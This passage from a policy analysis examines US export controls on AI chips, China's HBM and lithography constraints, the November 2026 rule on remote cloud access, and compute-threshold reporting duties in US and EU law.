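Slower memory is a more serious challenge to the 1 percent figure. In 2026 the 950PR, which uses slower memory, adds 379,000 H100-equivalents, three times as much as the chips with Chinese HBM. With both kinds of chip, Huawei can make about 2 percent of Nvidia's output without foreign memory, four times the HBM-only figure. Huawei's published plans up to 2029 don't include another chip like the 950PR, but it could change them if HBM stays scarce. New algorithms that need less memory bandwidth would make such chips more useful, but would also help Nvidia.

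The model also covers only Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, with the rest going to rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba. If these rivals get as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei does, all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.5 times Huawei's output in 2028, still less than 2 percent of Nvidia's.

The estimate for Nvidia is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's production from the company's share of the world's HBM, so a shortage of packaging or of TSMC's wafers would make the true lead smaller. The result also depends on Nvidia's unreleased Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes each chip has 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. With a terabyte and the same processor, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte would fall by three quarters, and its total lead would drop from about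 100 times to about 25 times.

Rated speed is a poor guide to how well thousands of chips work together. Huawei plans to make up for the weakness of each chip by connecting 8,192 of them in a system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. It hasn't published the network measurements that would show how well this works. Its software is also a handicap. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

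None of these changes alone would bring Huawei near parity by 2028. Epoch AI also gives a rough, optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei might then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028.

### The 2024 memory controls and the stockpile

The Commerce Department announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. US officials had signalled the controls for nine months, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), and Chinese buyers used that time to stock up. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung, which had failed to win the leading Western chip designers as HBM customers, sold 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in the last month.

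At eight stacks per chip, that one month supplied enough memory for up to 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. If the controls had taken effect on the day they were announced, more than half of the stockpile would not have existed.

The stockpile also made the controls look ineffective. By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, the first full year of the controls. But the stockpile only postponed the shortage. Almost 40 percent of Huawei's compute in 2026 still depends on memory from the stockpile and from smuggling in 2025, and Huawei will have to replace that supply in 2027.

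A second gap was that the rule covered HBM stacks sold on their own but not stacks already attached to a processor. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the memory. Because the companies' revenue has returned to normal, Patel and colleagues, who exposed the scheme, believe it has stopped. Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 also bring HBM into China, but Huawei can't use that memory in its own chips.

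### CXMT's attempt to replace foreign memory

CXMT entered the HBM business before the controls. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a report that CXMT was mass-producing HBM2 in 2024, on a line that Applied Materials and Lam Research had US licences to supply with machines. HBM2 was an old generation by then. CXMT wants to make HBM3E next, which SK Hynix and Samsung began producing commercially in 2024.

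At the end of October 2026, CXMT planned to begin limited HBM3E production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. These figures come from two anonymous sources in a Reuters report that The Standard published as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests and would cost more than foreign equivalents.

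If faulty layers caused all the losses in an eight-layer stack, a 25 percent yield would mean that about 84 percent of layers survive, while a 70 percent yield would require about 96 percent. At CXMT's implied rate of 84 percent, only about one twelve-layer stack in eight would work. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* reports similar problems with CXMT's older eight-layer HBM3, including trouble aligning the layers and making the roughly 3,000 vertical connections in each chip.

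Raising its yield from 25 to 70 percent would also give CXMT 2.8 times as much HBM from the same wafers, without new lithography machines. CXMT has money to work on this, since it raised $8.6 billion in a Shanghai share listing in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E for chips they hope to sell in 2027.

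Estimates of China's HBM output differ widely. AI Frontiers guessed at the start of 2026 that Chinese factories could make enough HBM for about 600,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 leaves out the HBM that goes to Huawei's rivals, but adding it wouldn't make up the difference. The reported yields fit the lower estimate better. Prices also suggest a severe shortage. HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more, and Huawei and three rivals raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent in 2026.

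### Lithography and other machines

SMIC and CXMT print their chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, mostly from ASML. These machines shine light through a thin film of water to print finer patterns. They can't print the smallest patterns in one exposure, so a factory splits the pattern for a chip layer across several, a method called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes time and adds errors.

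The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell China the more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and in 2023 it extended its restrictions to the best DUV models. As a result, SMIC can fit 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 percent and TSMC to keep its twofold lead until 2030. This lead is one reason Nvidia gets so much more compute from each gigabyte of memory than Huawei does.

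Critics focus on an older DUV model, the NXT:1980i. The Netherlands still lets certain Chinese companies buy it for ordinary chips, but it can also print the 7-nanometre processors in Huawei's AI chips. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) told a House committee that buyers stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines. Checking what a factory prints is much harder than checking which machine it bought. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls for rules based on what a machine can do, regardless of who buys it.

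Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft told ChinaTalk in *The Lithography Lever* that China has imported about 90 immersion machines a year, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of this type. Brown, who argues for a ban, calculated how many AI chips China could produce if it learned to make all the other equipment itself. With only the immersion machines it already has, all used for AI chips, China would produce about a tenth as many as the United States through 2035. If imports continue at the same rate, he sees scenarios in which China comes close to parity within ten years. Those scenarios also require American growth to slow and China to give AI chips priority over phones and cars, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

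Controls on other chipmaking machines also have gaps. Since December 2024 the United States has claimed authority over foreign chipmaking equipment that contains chips made with American technology, but it exempts companies in Japan and the Netherlands. Patel and colleagues found that when the United States adds a new restriction, these countries often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. Japanese suppliers can still sell CXMT leading machines for making the vertical connections in HBM.

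CXMT was also left off the Entity List, which names foreign companies that can't buy American technology without a special licence. AI Frontiers attributes this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45 percent of its revenue in China. CXMT had probably already bought enough machines for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027. A complete ban on new machines would therefore have little effect on memory production until then.

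### What the MATCH Act would require of allies

The MATCH Act tries to close these gaps by making allied controls as strict as American ones. Allied governments would have to restrict sales of key machines to the whole of China, not just to named companies. They would also have to require licences for anything their companies sell to advanced Chinese factories and for servicing machines already there. The Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* lists five companies whose factories the Senate bill would cover: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and the flash-memory maker YMTC. The House texts exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China.

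If the allies didn't comply in time, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. It could claim authority over any foreign machine with American content, however little, or restrict the parts that go into it, such as the light source. The House sponsors softened the terms between the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which they introduced in April, and the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which they offered for the defence bill in June:

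| | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for sales to listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Machines covered at a minimum | All immersion DUV, machines for HBM's vertical connections, and others | Machines in certain existing export-control categories |

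Both texts acknowledge that an extension would give China time to stockpile. At 90 machines a year, China would import about 59 during the 240-day grace period and 74 with the extension. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, so the grace period alone could increase that number by a fifth. Chinese companies could well order faster than usual, as they did with HBM in December 2024.

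Only the rules on servicing would affect machines already in China. Chipmakers there rely on ASML's engineers for repairs and software updates, so without them output would probably decline slowly as faults accumulated. The rate of decline is hard to predict because Chinese technicians would learn to do some of this work.

The Dutch government opposes the bill. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November 2026 that the Netherlands was working to stop it from passing (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. If the Dutch resisted a ban, whether it worked would depend on how much ASML needs American parts and how strictly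 Washington enforced its claim over them.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese production?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the proposed restrictions would accelerate China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in arguing this, but there is evidence for it. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead.

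CXMT shows how a ban can help a domestic supplier. Few customers would choose HBM3E that costs more and performs worse than SK Hynix's if they could buy either. Under the controls, CXMT gets customers who have no good alternative, and every stack it makes for them is practice in raising its yield. CXMT was making HBM2 and developing HBM3E in 2024, so the controls didn't start this effort, but they seem to have made it more urgent and more profitable.

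A ban on a product therefore works best together with a ban on the machines that make it. The product ban creates a protected market for Chinese memory, and the machine ban limits how fast CXMT can supply that market. Because CXMT has stayed off the Entity List and stocked up on machines, it has gained much of the benefit of the product ban while being only partly held back by the machine ban.

Lithography is much harder to replace than memory. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* predicted in 2019 that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. Seven years later, this prediction still looks sound. Brown doesn't expect China to make enough good DUV machines before the 2030s to expand its AI chip production substantially. Bernstein's figures cover all chipmaking equipment, so a growing Chinese share doesn't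 show that Chinese lithography is catching up.

The proposed limits on servicing could backfire. Hindustan Times cites a lithography veteran, writing under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein, who expects the Chinese lithography company Shanghai Aishengna to take over the abandoned machines, hire ASML's local staff and take some machines apart to learn how they work. It is unclear whether that would help China more than the lost maintenance would hurt it, but a ban on new sales alone wouldn't carry this risk.

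China may also find a way around its lag in lithography instead of catching up. CSIS warns against assuming that Chinese companies must move from DUV to EUV as their rivals did. Huawei plans to use a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuits, to fit more transistors into the same area with the machines it has. It reports a 54 percent gain in density on its first phone chip of this kind. AI chips are far larger, which makes stacking much harder. At the defect density Epoch AI uses as an illustration, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of two-layer chips made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030.

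The stacking relies on hybrid bonding, which joins two chips directly through tiny copper pads, and US export controls don't cover most of the machines that do it. Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one type, earned about 27 percent of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. AI Frontiers recommends that the United States restrict these machines before Chinese companies depend on them. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, so restricting foreign machines may not matter for long.

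## Computing power rented from data centres abroad

A Chinese developer that can't legally buy an Nvidia chip can rent one in Malaysia. It sends its code and data to the chip over the internet and gets the results back the same way. The chip stays in the building where its owner lawfully installed it, so a control on shipping chips doesn't prevent this use.

A rented chip comes with a building, cooling and electricity, so renting can relieve a shortage of power as well as one of chips. China probably has enough power for now and gains mainly from access to the chips.

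Chinese companies turned to renting partly because they could no longer freely buy advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. In October 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore then needed a licence to buy advanced chips, but no rule clearly stopped it from renting them from a Singaporean owner. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Smugglers took some of those chips to China, but many stayed, and Chinese customers used them remotely.

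### How much Chinese firms rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US computing power China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that providers don't publish a figure and, as far as its author knows, don't give one to the US government either. The best available estimates come from the newsletter ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk updated its model in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. IFP's October 2026 figures appear in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* and UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

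| Estimate | Rented compute, H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Over 0.9 million | More than a third |
| IFP, for 2026 | 1 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | About a fifth |
| IFP, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 31% |

The estimates agree more closely on the amount of rented computing power than on its share of China's total. ChinaTalk's latest figures imply a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents, while IFP puts it at 4.6 million. In April, ChinaTalk named remote access and smuggling as the two biggest sources of uncertainty in its count.

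About three quarters of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia, according to IFP. UA.News reports that Alibaba Cloud has six data centres in Malaysia and that ByteDance uses capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A Chinese-owned data centre would have needed a licence to import restricted Nvidia chips, so Alibaba's data centres aren't evidence that such chips are being rented.

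Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. The Chinese models that show signs of training on Blackwell chips came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Renting could explain those signs.

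As a rough estimate from IFP's figures, China's computing power would fall from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 3.6 million if it lost all its rented chips at the end of 2026. IFP expects the rest of China's computing power to reach 6 million by the end of 2027, so China would recover the loss within five or six months. It would still end 2027 with about a third less than IFP forecasts. ChinaTalk also estimates a six-month delay. The delay could be longer for frontier training, which depends more on rented clusters, and shorter if Chinese firms found replacements.

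### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, released a rule on remote access in mid-November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. BIS says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026).

The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' processing scores. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

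The limit applies to the capacity that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers without anyone needing a licence under this section. But the count appears to combine all restricted customers at a data centre, so ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit.

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading its Chinese customers over several sites. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", including those linked only digitally. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole".

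The rule's licence requirement also covers customers outside the restricted countries that train or supply models for an end user inside one, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Otherwise a Chinese firm could pay a Japanese company to rent the chips, train a model and hand it over.

Sellers have to find out who the data centre's customers are. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it didn't know about a restricted use, a seller must obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The National Law Review reports that BIS added the ownership check to prevent evasion "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted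 use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

The checks make chip sellers police cloud companies. A seller has a lot of influence over an operator that wants next year's chips but little over one that already has all it needs, so the rule also covers chips after delivery. If an operator later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even if somebody else imported them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that sellers who ship without a licence must warn recipients about this duty.

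Data centres that were already renting a "significant" amount to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS doesn't define "significant", but WilmerHale and A&O Shearman both think it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. A&O Shearman says data centres that miss the deadline could face future export restrictions. That threat is strongest while chips are scarce and operators want more of them.

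The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. The exemption applies only if the system can't generate text, images, audio, video or software, and the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. It will be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models, and a seller would have to rely on the operator to notice a change in use.

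### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to China. It will take into account how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials.

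Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the seller files monthly reports. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). They are due on the first business day of the following month. BIS will learn from them where American companies put their chips, but sellers don't have to report how much capacity each cloud customer rents.

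Under the five-country rule, an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence. The exemption doesn't cover remote access, so the company still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of those chips to Chinese firms.

### What 12 million TPP permits

An H100 has a score of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. The number is smaller for newer chips. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed it, as would five of the company's 72-chip GB200 racks.

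At 16-bit precision an H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second. Training runs achieve only part of that because chips spend time waiting for data. If 750 H100s run at 40 percent of their rated speed for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they perform:

750 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than seven times the compute used to train GPT-3. Judging by Heim and colleagues' comparison with AlphaFold 2, a model like GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would take the same cluster about 13 months. The rule allows this because it limits how much computing power customers can use at once, not how long they can use it. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the time by up to half. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, but its TPP stays the same because the score multiplies speed by bit length.

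A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power to train small and medium-sized models, adapt existing ones and test research ideas. It could also serve users, since 750 H100s can run about 20 copies of a large model if each copy needs a few dozen chips. But a frontier training run links tens of thousands of chips, and a popular chatbot needs far more than 20 copies.

The limit will allow more capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, which is one estimate for pretraining, in two years a 90-day run within the limit could produce a model that would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. BIS would have to lower the limit regularly to keep permitted models as weak as they are now.

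### Splitting contracts among providers

A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. The 7,500 chips would together deliver 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and each provider would still be within the limit.

The ten clusters would be much less useful than one cluster of 7,500 chips, because chips in a training run constantly exchange data, which is slow between distant buildings. If the developer connected the clusters for a single run, they might count as linked data centres. It isn't clear whether software that a customer installs creates such a link when the operators share nothing themselves. Each operator could also plausibly say it didn't know about the others.

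Splitting works better for jobs that don't need a fast connection. A developer can run separate experiments at separate sites, or answer users' questions from whichever site has room. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more than inference or small experiments.

Even so, Chinese firms couldn't keep renting at the present scale by splitting their rentals among data centres. To rent ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.2 million H100-equivalents in amounts below the limit, they would need about 1,600 unlinked data centres. Richardson, Yi and colleagues, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, assembled a dataset of 775 data centres outside the United States. If each rented 757 H100s to Chinese firms and none were linked, the total would be about 590,000, or half of ChinaTalk's estimate. The total could be higher if the dataset is incomplete, but many data centres have no AI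 chips to spare, and some belong to the same operator.

False identities are probably a bigger threat to the rule than small contracts. A front company with no visible Chinese owner could rent a whole cluster, and the data centre might pass on its customer records in good faith. To catch the company, someone would have to investigate who really owns it or notice who logs in.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in American data centres, because the rule doesn't apply to chips that haven't left the country. ChinaTalk expects officials to address this. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* doubt that the big American cloud companies would risk serving Chinese rivals in the meantime.

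### Can export law cover a service?

BIS told companies in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity didn't fall under the export rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. It confirmed this position in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Biden administration tried to restrict renting indirectly in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) put export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, which are the parameters a model learns in training. BIS presumed that some rentals for training would lead to an illegal export of those weights, as Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* explains. The framework also sorted countries into tiers and allowed each customer to buy 26.9 million TPP (about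 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

The AI industry objected to the framework, and friendly countries such as Israel and Iceland were not in the tier with free access to chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Lawyers concluded that Chinese firms were again free to rent computing power abroad. The November 2026 rule formally removes the tiers and the control on model weights.

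BIS now claims that some renting was illegal all along. Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to export chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS reads this requirement as covering chips for a data centre where a company with headquarters in China is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. It wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

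That reading is hard to accept because BIS wrote in its October 2023 rule that it was "concerned" about Chinese use of rented computing and was still considering a regulatory response. BIS would be unlikely to have written this if it thought the same rule had solved the problem.

BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export-control law to remote access through the cloud. Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale takes BIS's support as a sign that officials thought they needed a new law, and says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule.

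The best defence of the rule is that it still regulates chips. It requires a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer, and the customer's identity only determines whether the transaction needs one. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS describes the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls. This defence seems sound for new shipments, but it is weaker for a chip that has been in Johor since 2024 and only has a new remote user. The legal basis for the 90-day licences for existing providers is similarly uncertain, since WilmerHale finds that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition they would lift.

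Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing a law. The consultancy Capital Economics, cited by The Straits Times, expects the annual defence bill to include further limits on China's remote access. A law would be harder to challenge than BIS's reading of its existing powers, and harder for a later administration to withdraw.

### Who would enforce it, and at what cost

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS has to enforce it. BIS said so in its announcement, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says they had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone else. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule vigorously. BIS expects only about a hundred more licence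 applications a year, but investigating customers' hidden owners in dozens of countries would take much more work.

The rule also depends on foreign governments. Malaysia has told data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It has good reason to cooperate because the Commerce Department can impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia also has a lot to lose if Chinese demand falls, as it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021.

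The claimed costs are mostly forecasts so far. Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expects slower AI investment into 2027, especially in Malaysia and Thailand, while companies wait to learn who will get licences. But she expects demand from local businesses and governments to support other data-centre projects. A Johor property consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) says investors haven't left but have become more selective.

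While AI compute is scarce worldwide, a provider that turns away a Chinese firm can probably rent the chips to someone else and lose little. In a glut, the chips might sit idle, and the provider would have more reason to accept a customer with doubtful documents. The rule should therefore be easier to enforce during a global shortage, even though such a shortage also makes China's own worse.

### Evidence that would show an effect

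It is too early for evidence of the rule's effect. In early December 2026, it had been in force for less than a month, and existing providers still had more than two months to get a licence.

Licence decisions will be the first useful data. If BIS approves most applications, Chinese firms will keep their access and the rule will work mainly as a reporting duty. If it refuses most of them, the rule's effect will depend on whether providers end their contracts. Records of how much computing power each provider rents to restricted companies before and after 17 February 2027 would show whether they did.

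Prices could provide indirect evidence of whether the rule works. If it does, rental prices in South-East Asia should fall relative to prices elsewhere as Chinese customers leave, and Chinese firms should pay more for the computing power they can still get, including smuggled chips. A sudden increase in contracts for slightly less than 12 million TPP would suggest that customers are splitting their orders.

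New Chinese models will provide little evidence of the rule's effect for some time, because developers may have trained them before it began. Even afterwards, their lag behind American models will be a poor measure of that effect. ServerNews reports IFP's estimate that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China but that the best American models are only 6.5 months ahead. If compute alone determined the lag, a sixteenfold gap would mean about 23 months at the growth rate McGuire estimates for the largest training runs. IFP attributes part of the difference to distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs.

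The most useful records already exist in the cloud companies' billing systems. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American providers and their foreign resellers identify the real owner of every account, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule On* (2024). More than two years later, ChinaTalk was still calling for such customer checks. Under the November rule, the data centre's customer records go to the chip seller, which must be able to show them to BIS. That may help officials investigate a suspicious sale, but it doesn't give them a regular count of how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

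## Reporting duties triggered by training compute

The European Union and California require AI developers to report on their work once the compute used to train a model passes a threshold, and New York will do so from January 2027. A US executive order did the same between October 2023 and January 2025. These duties don't depend on compute being scarce, but they reach the right developers only if training compute identifies the models that governments worry about, which it does less well than it did in 2023.

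### The four thresholds

| | US executive order | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who must report | Developers of such models | Any company offering such a model in the EU | Anyone who has trained one or started to | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
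| Extra duties | – | – | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | – | "Serious incidents", no fixed number of days in the guidelines | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | – | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status, December 2026 | Revoked | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |

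President Biden's order covered general models that could pose serious risks to national security. Ansari notes that it also applied to cloud providers with clusters that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that many operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

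The EU also has a lower threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

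The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that only the most advanced models present. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

California's law, reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two levels of duties. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50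 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. About every three months, these larger developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53's fines apply only to the larger developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold has to report an incident, but faces no civil penalty under the law if it doesn't.

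New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires larger developers to file a disclosure statement naming their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to share the cost of the office that supervises them. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

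A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the Commission's guidelines give this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Developers choose the model size and token count and reserve the chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission then if it will exceed the threshold. A government could also order an audit before training begins, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes.

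A high threshold also exempts small developers from reporting. The same paper projected that only a few companies would be capable of frontier training runs in the coming years, and that each would do one or two a year. At 40 percent of its rated speed, an H100 would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, far more than a university department or an ordinary start-up could obtain.

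The main alternative to compute thresholds was to test models for dangerous abilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that supports thresholds, argues that tests can't reveal failures nobody has thought to test for. The Commission found it infeasible to list precisely which tasks make a model general-purpose. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one for now.

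Any threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, simplifies the risk it stands for, because a model does not suddenly change when its training compute passes that number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, points out that most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides developers into two groups.

### What counts towards the total

California and New York count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. Neither state clearly says whether a company that modifies another company's model must count the original run. If it must, it could become a frontier developer by making a small change to a large open model.

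Under the Commission's guidelines, all compute that contributes to the model's abilities generally counts, including the compute used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to train any existing weights that the developer builds into the model also counts.

When adding up training compute, a developer may leave out safety tests and exploratory research that helps only through what its staff learn. It may also leave out reward models, the separate models that grade a system's answers during reinforcement learning. These exclusions make the total easier to calculate, but they omit much of the work behind a modern model.

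The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and so doesn't notify, may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Unlike the chip export rules, the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its bit length, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't change the total.

### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

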